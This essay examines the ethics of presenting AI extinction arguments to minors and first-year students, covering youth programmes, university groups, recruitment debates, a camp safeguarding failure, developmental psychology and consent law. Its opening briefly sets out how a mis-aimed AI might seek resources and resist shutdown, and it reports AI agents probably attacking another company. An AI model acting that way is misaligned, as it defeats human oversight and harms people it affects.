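# Ethical standards for presenting AI catastrophe arguments to minors and first-year students

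## What are young people told about AI catastrophe, and by whom?

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For a long time, researchers and philosophers mostly discussed such arguments among themselves. In the 2020s, online courses, student societies, campaign groups and video channels began presenting them to teenagers and new undergraduates. Most of these efforts are part of AI safety, the research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. The organisers, meaning anyone who runs a talk, course, club, camp or campaign event on the subject, want different things from their listeners, and some hope that listeners will spend their careers on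 the problem.

The argument for AI catastrophe goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, and they are making quick progress. They train these systems by rewarding outputs they like rather than writing the behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell from the finished system what it will aim at in situations the training didn't cover. A system that pursued almost any aim over a long period would do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off, so even a slightly wrong aim could set it against the people in charge. If it were also more capable than those people, they might lose, and they would not get a second try. Competition adds to the risk because a company that stops to check its work falls behind those that don't. The main reason for doubt is that the later steps are forecasts about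 systems far more powerful than any that exist, and the misbehaviour of present systems is only indirect evidence for them. A critic can accept every failure on record and still expect developers to find and fix the faults well before any system could do something irreversible. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

Students often first hear a milder version of the catastrophe argument, which they could accept and still find extinction far-fetched. In April 2026, Yixiong Hao, a third-year student who co-directs Georgia Tech's AI safety society, told the university's news service that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that market incentives fail to account for the risk.

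The subject became more pressing for students during 2026. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety student groups, reports that many applicants to its programmes trace their interest to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, or to the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's own AI agents probably attacked another AI firm in July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Applications to SPAR, Kairos's research training programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though Kairos says more of them are weak.

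### Before university

Two online programmes, Leaf and Non-Trivial, work with teenagers. In an autumn 2026 post, *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, they reported that about 800 teenagers had graduated from their flagship courses that year and more than 1,500 from lighter ones.

Leaf takes students aged 15 to 19, according to Leaf's *Exceptional courses for exceptional students*, and charges on a sliding scale, with around 40% of families paying nothing. It runs four five-week courses, one called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI and the others covering moral philosophy, biology and history. For winter 2026, Leaf enrolled 368 of 3,901 applicants, using puzzle tests and questions meant to bring out altruism and honesty. Non-Trivial takes people aged 14 to 20 who have not yet started university. They carry out research projects, with scholarships for the best. Its founder announced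 it in July 2022 as "an EA learning platform for teenagers", a title still listed in EA Forum's *Effective altruism outreach in schools*. The two programmes now share a legal home and a main funder, the philanthropy Carina Initiatives. Leaf's autumn cohort begins on 12 October 2026, and Non-Trivial is recruiting for the winter.

Schools mostly act as a channel for outside organisations. In 2024 Leaf's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI* appeared in the directory of STEM Learning, a British body that supports science teachers, with a note that most successful applicants would have, or expect, a high proportion of top grades at GCSE, the exams that English pupils sit at 16. In April 2026 a flyer from Leaf (2026) was on the website of Parkstone, a school in Poole on the English south coast. The flyer offers live seminars with student mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League, help with university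 and job applications, and a way into further fellowships. This description is accurate, but Leaf and Non-Trivial's post to the EA community describes what the same courses provide to other organisations. In it they invite organisations to recruit from a database of more than 500 alumni, and report passing over 1,500 individual referrals and 15,000 newsletter subscriptions to partner bodies so far that year. One of the partners is 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA.

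It is hard to tell how much the courses change participants' minds. The winter participants rated the change in their career plans at an average of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 82.5% said their view of the world's most pressing problems had shifted. But Leaf ran the course and collected these answers itself, with no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not attend. The career-plan average was up from 4.7 in the previous cohort, which Leaf suspects is partly because it admitted students who were less settled on a degree. That detail matters more than the averages for judging influence, since the students who hadn't yet chosen were apparently the ones whose plans changed.

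Two residential summer camps, SPARC in the United States and ESPR in Europe, are older and much smaller. They teach probability, decision-making and related subjects to mathematically gifted secondary-school students, and AI is one topic among many. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has funded both.

Campaign groups and video channels have no admissions tests. PauseAI, an activist movement with local chapters and online groups, wants the public to understand the risk of extinction and to demand that governments build "a pause button", as the directory *In-person AI safety communities* (2026) puts it. The directory listed PauseAI as very active in March 2026. Encode, which a Californian high-school student named Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, campaigns for AI legislation and is centred on young people. Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni have gone on to work or volunteer at both organisations. On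 YouTube, Rob Miles explains AI safety research to a general audience, and his viewers continue the discussion on a chat server. Rational Animations makes animated films on similar themes and was one of the six partners to which Leaf's applicants could subscribe. A fourteen-year-old can watch these videos alone, without any organiser knowing.

### University groups

At university, young people usually hear about AI catastrophe in a student society. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 guide that pooled the opinions of organisers from 13 such groups, put the number worldwide at about 70, up from nearly none a few years before, and said that many had split off from EA societies. Counts for 2026 are partial. In July, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which exists to start such groups, reported in *Help us launch AI safety university groups* that it had found them at 37 of the top 100 universities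 in the United States. Kairos listed 65 student organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries on Pathfinder, its support programme, for autumn 2025, and by 2026 the programme had grown to over 100 organisers a semester. If the ratio of organisers to universities stayed the same, Pathfinder alone would now support groups on close to 80 campuses, so the worldwide total has very likely passed 70, though it is unclear by how much.

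Most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It used to pay student organisers directly, but handed that work over to Kairos in July 2025, according to Kairos's announcement at the time. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Pathfinder's stated aim is to help organisers prepare "themselves and their group members for careers in the field".

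### From the club fair to the career call

Hannah is a hypothetical first-year student who is 18, legally an adult, and unsure whether she wants to stay in computer science. Her path follows the one that organisers describe with unusual frankness in the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, though some parts come from elsewhere.

Hannah finds the group at the club fair. At Yale in autumn 2025, she would have had to tell apart three clubs with nearly the same name. *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, in the Yale Daily News, reported that one built technical projects, one discussed policy, and one, Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment, dealt with long-term risk. The students at the Georgia Tech stall have rehearsed their talking points and dressed well, on the theory that a group that wants people to leave prestigious paths must look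 as serious as the employers on those paths. Groups differ in whether they mention extinction at the stall. Hannah gives the students her email address and goes to a talk with food and an audience of about 45.

Next she applies to the **introductory fellowship**, which is more like an evening class than a paid research post. Students read and discuss in a small group for six to eight weeks, with no academic credit. In autumn 2025 Georgia Tech's organisers accepted 18 of the 67 undergraduates who applied for the technical version, and in spring 38 of 50. The technical groups finished at about half their starting size. The organisers plan to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on strategy and the motivation for AI safety, so later participants will hear more of the catastrophe argument and less about engineering.

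While Hannah is reading, the organisers are assessing her. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative advises other groups to look for talent during the fellowship and to devote most of their time to a few people. It relies mainly on one-to-one conversations, and its leaders hold about four a week with newcomers. They reason that blogs and talks will not persuade someone to change her default career, and that she needs repeated contact and personal advice. If Hannah seems reliable, clear-headed and aware of what she doesn't know, the organisers will recommend her for projects and workshops and tell her she would make a good organiser.

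In the spring she goes on a **retreat**, a residential event where newcomers spend a few days talking with committed members. Some groups run their own for members only. Others send people to the Global Challenges Project, a series of three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. When Kairos took over the series, Topaz, who announced the change on its behalf, praised the workshops' record of motivating talented people to contribute. Kairos expects to have held six in-person workshops between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. It calls this format the best it knows for getting people who have already encountered the ideas to move into full-time work. Some critics distrust the format for the same reason.

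Finally, Hannah has a **career call** with an organiser or an adviser from a body such as 80,000 Hours. They discuss what she should study, which summer programme she should choose, and perhaps whether she should finish her degree at all. Kairos reports that more people are making risky moves into the field, such as dropping out of university. It now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to get from the programme to useful work, where it once assumed one to three years.

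Few first-years go all the way from a campus AI safety group to a career in the field. Georgia Tech's group took more than 150 people into its fellowships over the year and placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and jobs, at least one of them a doctoral student. These figures don't give a success rate, because not all the placed members joined that year. Organisers at the University of British Columbia had hoped to interest one to three students and drew over 30 to each event, but UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the effect on careers as unclear and, on thin evidence, "significant but not huge". One first-year at Georgia Tech, Ishan Khire, went to a general meeting, joined the fellowship, and through people he met there joined a faculty member's project on the structure of proteins, which is an ordinary and rather good outcome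 for an undergraduate. However, in a 2023 survey cited by AI Safety Seeding Initiative, people who work on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence on their careers more often than anything else. The survey reached only people who had stayed, so it can't show how many passed through a group and left, or how they felt about it afterwards.

### Teaching, campaigning and recruiting

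The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) offers an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and, according to Physics Today (2026), hopes to offer a whole degree one day. A student in that class may conclude that we are not doomed and get a good mark for arguing it well. Teaching differs from the other two things that organisers do with the catastrophe argument because a teacher succeeds when students understand the argument and can judge it, whatever they conclude.

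A campaigner wants the listener to support a policy, such as a pause, and to act on that support. Nobody expects a campaigner to be neutral, and an audience that knows it is hearing one side can allow for that. He should still tell the truth and be open about being a campaigner. A recruiter wants something larger: the listener's time, her choice of degree, and possibly her career. If his advice turns out badly, she bears the consequences. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of him. He should say what he wants from her and weigh her interests even when the field could use more people. This is a moral argument, not an empirical finding, but it rests on the fairly uncontroversial principle that anyone who asks another person to take a risk should tell her about it.

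Labels are poor guides to which of the three is going on. An introductory fellowship has a syllabus and a discussion leader, like a seminar, but its organisers also use it to find future colleagues. In the interview with Georgia Tech, Hao explained that he thinks he can do little directly in the next few years and has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems". The outcomes that organisers count are a more useful sign. Georgia Tech's group counts placements, while Leaf counts certificates and satisfaction, as any course might, and also changed career plans, referrals and newsletter subscriptions.

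Ordinary university departments also recruit. Physicists are pleased when a first-year switches to physics, and universities track how many students choose each subject. XLab runs a ten-week summer research fellowship alongside its class. Recruiting is nothing to be ashamed of. But a physics lecturer does not usually pick out the promising students in week three and arrange private conversations about leaving their present path, and she marks the others by the same standard whether or not they stay. Most of the programmes that reach the young do at least two of these things at once, often in the same hour, and a sixteen-year-old on a video call has little chance of noticing when one turns into the other.

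## Should organisers approach under-18s at all?

Most of the debate about taking these ideas to under-18s took place inside effective altruism, when AI was only one of the movement's causes. People argued mainly about whether such outreach works, and less about whether it is fair to the pupils. The two questions are hard to settle separately, because much of what makes outreach to teenagers effective also makes people uneasy about it.

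### What the school workshops achieved

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) set out in 2016 to teach EA ideas to school pupils, mostly aged 16 to 18. Its course covered ethics, charities, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change and careers, with a unit on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI was at most a small part of the course, so SHIC's record is better evidence about outreach in schools than about presenting AI catastrophe arguments.

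SHIC began with volunteers, recruiting 11 university students in six countries to set up school groups, but this produced no groups. It also asked pupils to lead clubs. After introductory calls with 98 of them, 82 pupils filled in the survey at the start of the course and 21 the one at the end, though the real numbers were probably higher. In 2018 SHIC switched to paid instructors, who gave 106 workshops to 2,580 participants, mainly around Vancouver. In a typical session, pupils compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a real donation.

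In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (March 2019), Bullock and Low judged the workshops by whether schools booked them, whether pupils' survey answers shifted, and whether some pupils stayed involved afterwards. A quarter of the schools they contacted booked at least one workshop, and the answers shifted slightly in the direction they hoped for. But five pupils came to the first advanced workshop, and two of those five came to the second. Bullock and Low counted 508 invitations to the advanced workshops, while a review two months later counted 392, so by either count about one invited pupil in a hundred turned up. SHIC stopped its outreach, partly because donors wanted to see lasting engagement.

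SHIC's manager, Catherine Low, wrote that later review, *High School EA Outreach*, with about a dozen contributors. One contributor, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, added up what all the projects in it had achieved with more than five years of full-time work. He counted three students who had joined a university group or changed career because of the outreach, 10 to 20 who had eaten less meat or started fundraisers, and less than $20,000 for recommended charities. Baxter Bullock, a co-founder of SHIC, thought this was the wrong way to judge the outreach because any effects would come years later, when a former pupil applied to university or inherited money.

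SHIC found little sign of harm. Of 20 teachers who answered a survey, 19 were satisfied with the programme and one thought parts of it unnecessarily distressing. Two other teachers, both at one school, told the instructor that the existential-risk section was too alarmist for pupils of about 14. No parent or pupil complained. But SHIC mostly avoided the name "effective altruism", partly so that parents and teachers would not worry that it was recruiting for a movement. This makes the lack of complaints weaker evidence, because the parents most likely to object probably didn't know about the movement.

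### The case for trying again

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (Buck, 2020) argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the failed projects, which were too short and chose their audiences too loosely. He thought a few hours of talks to a mixed group of undergraduates would have failed too. In his view, university groups did better because they drew on thousands of able students and kept in touch with the interested ones. The closest equivalents for school pupils were the SPARC and ESPR camps, and he knew of a fair number of alumni who now worked on problems the movement considers most important. He recommended finding places with many promising pupils and engaging them over weeks or months, in settings where they would get to know other interested people.

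Some of the benefits he listed were for the pupils, who would have longer to practise thinking well and would hear the ideas before making decisions that the ideas might improve. Others were for the recruiter. Teenagers have more free time and fewer people competing for it, and they might be "easier to convert" because they set a lower bar for who counts as knowledgeable or interesting.

Buck also tried to estimate how much the delay matters. A pupil just starting high school is about four years younger than a university first-year. If the movement values each year's work 10% less than the year before's, recruiting her is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). If reaching her also costs 35% less, which he found plausible, recruiting either student gives about the same value for money. This is a reasonable way to compare two recruiting budgets, but it leaves out whether the pupil herself is better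 off, which he treated separately.

He acknowledged that early contact with the rationality community, a neighbouring movement devoted to clearer thinking, might leave a teenager feeling cut off from ordinary society and less willing to do the dull work that university admission requires. A pupil who had loved mathematics might drop it to study AI safety and end up a worse thinker. Thinking about AI risk disorients some people, and he suspected the young were more vulnerable. Near the end he mentioned, in one line, the risk of abuse if more organisations worked with minors in person. He didn't think any of these problems was decisive.

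### Replies from the movement

The word "convert" drew the quickest objection in the comments under Buck's post. Darius Meissner advised against it because it made people uncomfortable and could damage the movement's reputation. Buck answered that it was standard marketing language. Ryan Carey replied that marketers use it for a specific action, such as a purchase, and that without one it sounds like a change of religion. A commenter posting as HowieL thought it especially dangerous to use about school pupils, given how many cults and near-cults had formed in communities close to EA. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said he tried instead to give people information that would help them make better decisions "by their own lights", which is a different aim from converting them and would be judged by different outcomes.

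Neel Nanda attended ESPR at 17 and loved it, but still found outreach to school pupils more ethically questionable than outreach to university students. He thought pupils are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. He admitted that undergraduates are impressionable too, though less so, and that any line between the two groups is arbitrary.

The classroom evidence on how impressionable minors are is mixed. Sebastian Becker, a contributor to Low's review, taught a class of 10- and 11-year-olds who mostly favoured PlayPumps, a water charity, before his lesson and voted overwhelmingly for a malaria charity after it. He was surprised at how easily the arguments persuaded them. But a former SHIC club leader, commenting on the same review, remembered schoolmates who were far more sceptical than expected, including 13- and 14-year-olds who asked whether eating less factory-farmed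 meat would only make it cheaper for everyone else.

Peter Hurford worried that because good pupils work hard to be liked by people in authority, they may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. SHIC's own figures fit this. In its end-of-workshop survey, 18% of pupils said they were interested in the advanced sessions, but hardly any came. This suggests that feedback forms are unreliable. It's also mildly reassuring, since most of these pupils went along with the adult only briefly. Pupils who join a selective course lasting weeks, with a mentor and a certificate, have more reason to keep agreeing.

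The original post barely mentioned parents. A commenter, tamgent, pointed out that parents might object, perhaps publicly, if a pupil gave away her pocket money, moved country or changed career plans because of something she had read. The comment was mostly about reputation, but there is also a moral reason to involve parents. They are responsible for their child's welfare, know her better than any organiser does, and will probably be the ones helping her if a plan goes wrong.

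Both sides cited data on age. Buck had once asked the committed EAs at a small workshop whether they had heard of the movement before turning 18, and about two-thirds raised their hands. Todd replied with the 2019 EA Survey, in which the most engaged respondents had first heard of it at a median age of 22. He also said that people who got involved at 18 were about as engaged as those who got involved at 40, but he corrected this in the thread in June 2021, after Eli Rose re-examined the data. People who joined at 18, and even at 15 to 17, were more engaged than those who joined at 40. Todd now counted this in favour of reaching young people.

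David Moss, who had analysed the survey, reported that engagement peaked among people who got involved at 20. Those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were a little less engaged, though there were too few of them to be sure. Fewer than 5% of respondents had heard of EA before they were 18. In the 2020 edition, Rethink Priorities found that respondents first got involved at a median age of 24.

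People who joined EA as teenagers and stayed long enough to answer a survey were roughly as committed as everyone else. But people who joined at 16 and left at 19 mostly don't answer EA surveys, and nobody knows how many there are. Even complete figures would measure commitment to the movement rather than whether joining early had been good for the person. Moss later commented that many people reached at school might otherwise have been reached at university. He thought it a shame that so little had been done to compare outreach at different ages, since the comparison would be fairly easy.

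If he is right about university, waiting harms the movement less than Buck feared, and the pupil may not lose much either. Todd thought that most of the advice EA can offer at school is what any sensible adult would say: go to a good university, take quantitative subjects to keep options open, and find interesting projects.

### What went wrong at ESPR

One commenter, Matthew van der Merwe, thought the risk of abuse deserved much more than a line, because one of the two camps in Buck's example had already had a serious safeguarding failure. Safeguarding means protecting minors and vulnerable adults from abuse, neglect and other harm. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and helped run ESPR, published an account of what happened.

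In 2017 CFAR let a man it names only as Brent help at the camp. It had not yet heard any allegation of abuse against him, but many of its staff already found him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. During the camp, after persuading a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission, he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed, and CFAR believes that no students were harmed.

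CFAR did not invite him to another youth programme, but it kept admitting him to some of its other events. In April 2018 its complaints panel advised against banning him, although a former partner had told the panel that he was abusive. After allegations became public that September, CFAR informed the ESPR students and their parents, disbanded the panel, and parted ways with the staff member who had passed on the request. It now considers it credible that he abused at least two partners. CFAR blamed itself for spending a lot of time on its curriculum and very little on vetting volunteers. Nobody had looked up the man's past writings, which might have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out. CFAR described new policies that make it easier for staff to veto an invitation or register a concern, and it promised to be more careful about whom it invites. It did not mention criminal-record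 checks or rules on private contact between adults and students, which a school would regard as the minimum.

This single case can't show how common such failures are, but it does show why good intentions are not enough. The staff noticed the warning signs, but their friendships with the man and their tolerance for odd behaviour made the signs easier to discount. A close-knit community that prides itself on tolerating unusual people should expect this problem and plan for it. Jan Kulveit wrote in the 2020 thread that ESPR had since changed in various ways and was not trying to maximise the number of students who ended up in EA.

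### The stake of the young

Probably the best reason to talk to teenagers about AI catastrophe is that they have the most to lose, though the 2020 thread hardly mentioned it. A fifteen-year-old today can expect to live into the 2090s. If the argument is right, the future at risk is mostly hers, and she can't yet vote on what governments do about it. It would be strange to leave the people who will live with the outcome longest out of the discussion. Some teenagers, like Encode's founder, get involved without being approached.

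I find this convincing as a reason to inform her.

A teenager's stake in the future is a much weaker reason to recruit her than to inform her. A patient has more at stake in her diagnosis than anyone else, so the doctor should tell her what it is, but that gives the doctor no right to enrol her in a trial. The teenager's long future is also a reason for caution, because if the catastrophe argument turns out to be wrong and she has given up a degree because of it, she will live with that mistake for longer than an older recruit would.

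Many people in AI safety have short timelines, meaning that they expect AI to match or exceed people at most work within a few years. The shorter an organiser's timelines, the weaker the case for recruiting the fourteen-year-old, unless the organiser expects her to skip the usual years of study. In Buck's calculation, raising the yearly discount from 10% to 30% cuts the value of recruiting her from 66% to about 24% of the value of recruiting the first-year. Organisers still have good reason to tell her the truth about what they expect.

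Supporters also point out that teenagers will meet these ideas anyway. The people quoted in *Interviews with former EA teens* mostly did so alone, through a podcast, a blog, or a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that one read at 13. Several were glad they had, and Arun Jose thought his life would have been a lot worse otherwise. Celeste left her family at 17, was living near many people from the EA and rationality communities by 18, and says her life improved immediately. She also thinks it is almost always bad to belong to only one community. Another interviewee, an unnamed professor, worried that people under 25 are prone to extremes and could become unhappy if they took the idea of maximising the good too seriously. The interviewer already knew how to reach this handful of people, so their contentment is weak evidence about teenagers in general.

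Their stories make it hard to defend saying nothing to under-18s. A pupil who has watched a dozen alarming videos may be better off with a patient adult who can tell her which claims experts dispute. SHIC's instructors found that many pupils already thought human extinction was more likely than specialists did, and guessed that the lesson had reassured these pupils.

### Deliberate influence

An anonymous commenter in the 2020 thread went further and argued that if other people's values will influence the young anyway, EA might as well carefully share its own. Nanda disagreed, writing that people don't by default encounter influence as strong and deliberate as what Buck was proposing. Another commenter, Linch, added that EA's values are "more totalizing" than most alternatives.

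Nanda's claim is too strong. Churches, cadet forces, sports coaches and parents all spend years deliberately shaping teenagers. Most of them differ from an AI safety programme in that parents usually know what they are and can take the child out. A football coach also wants to influence how a girl spends her Saturdays, while the programme wants to influence what she studies, where she donates and what career she chooses. The difference is one of degree, but it is large when admired adults select a pupil for her talent, work with her for weeks, introduce her to new friends and have jobs in mind for her. Buck recommended a design close to this because it works. SHIC's eighty-minute visits were less worrying largely because they had so little effect.

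### Teaching without recruiting

An organiser could try to keep the benefits and avoid the objection by teaching the subject first and recruiting later. Low came fairly close to this before she managed SHIC, when she taught 16-hour courses on effective altruism to 41 older pupils at the New Zealand school where she worked. Parents could find out what their daughters were studying, and a couple of them told her they had enjoyed discussing it at home. Low noticed that younger pupils treated the material as an intellectual exercise, while final-year pupils were the most engaged. The younger pupils' response was disappointing for recruitment but not for teaching, because thinking through a hard question without having to act on the answer is a good use of a lesson.

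Teaching still influences people. Two of the 41 pupils stayed visibly interested in EA, and one of them switched from medicine to microbiology to work on global public health risks. Teachers can't prevent this kind of influence and shouldn't want to, but a pupil should make such a choice by thinking about the material, not because an adult is steering her towards a vacancy.

Funding is a harder problem. In 2018, schools wanted SHIC's workshops, teachers liked them, and pupils seemed to learn something. Those results would have satisfied a charity that existed only to teach, but SHIC closed because too few pupils came back. Any programme whose funders pay for future talent will face the same pressure to judge its work by how many pupils stay involved, however scrupulous its staff are.

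The programmes now running look more like Buck's proposal than like SHIC. Leaf's selective courses may well be good teaching, but Leaf and Non-Trivial also refer their alumni to partner organisations. Some of those referrals will have led seventeen-year-olds to what they were looking for. To answer the objection, a programme could instead give them a public list of opportunities and let them make contact themselves. It could also stop counting minors' changed career plans as a success.

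Pupils often choose a degree before they turn 18, and an organiser who refused to discuss that choice would be unhelpful. The organiser can answer a pupil's questions and suggest subjects that keep her options open, but has no good reason to ask a sixteen-year-old to commit to the cause. If the cause is as important as the organiser believes, she can still join it at 18.

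## At what age can a young person agree to take part without a parent?

There is no single age, because taking part can mean anything from reading a public message board to spending a week away from home. The answer depends on what the young person is agreeing to, how well someone of that age can judge it, and what the law requires. Consent here means permission that the law recognises, and for a minor it usually has to come from a parent. Assent is the minor's own agreement. If a mother signs her son up for a camp he doesn't want to attend, the camp has her consent but not his assent.

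### How well teenagers judge

Psychologists distinguish between how well people reason when calm and how well they restrain themselves when something is exciting, upsetting or risky. *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of both in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from eleven countries. The tests included a short intelligence test, a planning puzzle, a gambling task, choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, a questionnaire about resisting friends, and a driving game in which the player decides whether to brake at a yellow light. Reasoning reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint only after 18. The researchers concluded that the law can reasonably set one age for decisions that mostly need clear thinking and a later one for decisions that also need self-control.

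If this carries over to AI outreach, a 16-year-old can follow the catastrophe argument in a lesson about as well as an adult can, but she is less able to decide, late at night at a camp full of new friends, whether to change her degree. This is an inference, because none of the tests involved a frightening forecast or an invitation to join a cause. The study also compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up.

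Icenogle's doctoral dissertation on the same sample, *Coming of Age* (2018), found that self-restraint matured later than reasoning in the United States, but there were many exceptions elsewhere. In Kenya and Jordan, at least one of the two abilities showed no clear pattern with age, and in some countries self-restraint matured no later than reasoning. She thought it unclear whether the results should guide policy outside the United States, which is a problem for an online course that admits teenagers from any country.

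The best-known experiment on the influence of friends is Gardner and Steinberg's *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). Its 306 participants were aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and over. They completed two questionnaires about risk and one risk-taking task, and were randomly assigned to do so alone or with two others of the same age. In company, people took more risks and thought more about the benefits than the costs, and the effect was stronger in the two younger groups. On the task, company doubled risky behaviour among the youngest group and raised it by half among the undergraduates, but made little difference to the oldest group. This is relevant to university clubs because the undergraduates were legally adults, yet company still affected them more than it affected people a few years older.

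Later experiments have found less consistent peer effects. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?*, had 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 play the driving game alone or with two classmates of the same sex. Playing with classmates made no difference overall. Boys took more risks than girls when they played with classmates, but not when they played alone. Only 79 pupils finished the game with classmates, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In *Explore with Me*, another experiment with adolescents, an audience of peers reduced risk-taking but made participants more inclined to explore. The claim that teenagers lose their judgement whenever their friends are in the room is therefore too strong.

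Research on social influence is closer to what happens at a talk on AI catastrophe, where an adult tells young people how dangerous something is. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) asked 563 people to rate the riskiness of everyday situations, showed them ratings from teenagers or adults, and asked them to rate the situations again. People of every age moved towards the ratings they had seen, and younger people moved further. Most age groups gave more weight to adults, and only young adolescents gave more weight to other teenagers, which matters when a programme uses student mentors.

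*Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, a follow-up with 590 new participants, again found that social influence weakened between late childhood and late adolescence. The researchers suggested that older people may be surer of their ratings because they have been in the situations they rated more often. Nobody has been through an AI catastrophe, so a 30-year-old at the same talk has no such experience either.

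### Why the evidence doesn't yield a birthday

The behavioural evidence gives only weak support to those who argue that nobody should make large commitments before 25 because the brain is still developing until then. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Across 17 tasks, executive function, which includes planning, holding things in mind and stopping oneself from acting, improved quickly between the ages of 10 and 15, improved a little more up to 18, and levelled off between 18 and 20.

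Averages also hide how much people of the same age differ. Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, cite a test of self-control on which many 16- and 17-year-olds already did as well as adults. In a large brain-imaging study of people aged 8 to 22, memory performance varied much more between individuals than with age. Romer and colleagues also reject the idea that teenagers ignore information about danger. In American surveys running since 1975, teenagers drank and smoked less in the years when they thought these habits were riskier. This is a good reason to give teenagers accurate information and to be careful with risk estimates, since they will take bad ones seriously too.

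In *Kids Are Not So Different* (2022), Buss examines the US Supreme Court's use of developmental psychology to justify treating offenders under 18 differently. She argues that the science can't support a line at 18, because the relevant traits keep developing well into the twenties. She considers keeping 18 anyway, because so many other rights and duties begin then, but prefers a different solution for criminal law. The case for keeping 18 works better for a volunteer club. An organiser can check a teenager's date of birth but can't reliably judge their maturity, and he has a reason to overrate it if he wants them to come.

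### What the law requires

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, protects the teenager's access to ideas and the parent's role. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' guidance if it suits the child's growing abilities. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views may express them on matters that affect her, and those views should count for more as she matures. Article 13 gives her the freedom to seek and receive information and ideas of all kinds, within limits set by law. Under Article 17, governments should ensure that children can get material from varied sources and encourage guidelines that protect them from harmful material.

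None of these articles sets an age for going to a talk. The Convention binds governments that have ratified it, which do not include the United States, and it places no direct duty on a volunteer club. A club can still follow its general approach of giving parents less say as the child grows up.

In England, people often use the Gillick test. Victoria Gillick, a mother, objected to government guidance that allowed doctors, in some circumstances, to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without a parent's consent. In 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her. It held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a child may be competent to agree to a simple treatment but not a complicated one.

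People who work with children have used this test for other decisions, and it addresses the right question, which is whether the young person understands what is involved. But the case was about medical care, and it gives a club no general power to go ahead without parental consent. A doctor has professional training and a duty to act in the patient's interests. A student volunteer who hopes to recruit a 15-year-old has neither, and should not be the one to decide whether she is competent to agree.

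Fixed ages appear mainly in data law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, when an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, children can give that consent themselves from age 16. Member states may lower the age to as little as 13. Below the national age, a parent must authorise the consent. The United Kingdom set the age at 13 in its Data Protection Act 2018. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the user is under 13. Several governments have been debating higher ages for online services, so organisers should look up the current rule.

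European and British data law applies to even a small volunteer club if it keeps a membership list. The age rule covers only online services, so it doesn't apply to a paper sign-up sheet at a school, but the club still needs a lawful reason to keep the names and must explain how it will use them. The American act mostly exempts non-profit groups. In all three places, being old enough to agree to a website's use of her data doesn't give a 13-year-old the right to go to a weekend camp, though people tend to read too much into these ages.

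For a student society, its own university's rules may matter more than any of this. Imperial College London's guidance, updated in August 2026, requires a safeguarding risk assessment before any activity in which its staff or students, paid or voluntary, have contact with under-18s. At least two adults must be present, and the guidance cites a recommended minimum of one adult for every ten young people aged 13 to 18. Staff and students should avoid being alone with a minor. Moving an event online requires a new assessment. Organisers normally submit assessments by a monthly deadline, so a society will have trouble arranging a school visit at a few days' notice.

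### What a signature covers

A parent who signs a form may be agreeing to several things without noticing that they are separate: that her son may attend, that he will hear an adult argue that everyone he knows could die, and that the organisers may photograph him, keep his details and contact him afterwards. A father might be happy for his daughter to hear the argument but object to two years of recruitment emails, or to her picture appearing on a campaign group's website.

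Ordinary forms cover everything on that list better than they cover the frightening material. Imperial tells organisers to consider what consent they need, and mentions emergency contacts, medical information, and photography or filming. The content of the event comes up only indirectly, as one factor in deciding how many staff to bring. This is reasonable for most university outreach, where the subject is chemistry or engineering and the main danger is a minor accident. But if a society copied the list for a talk on extinction, its form would leave out the content of the talk, which is what would be most likely to bother a parent.

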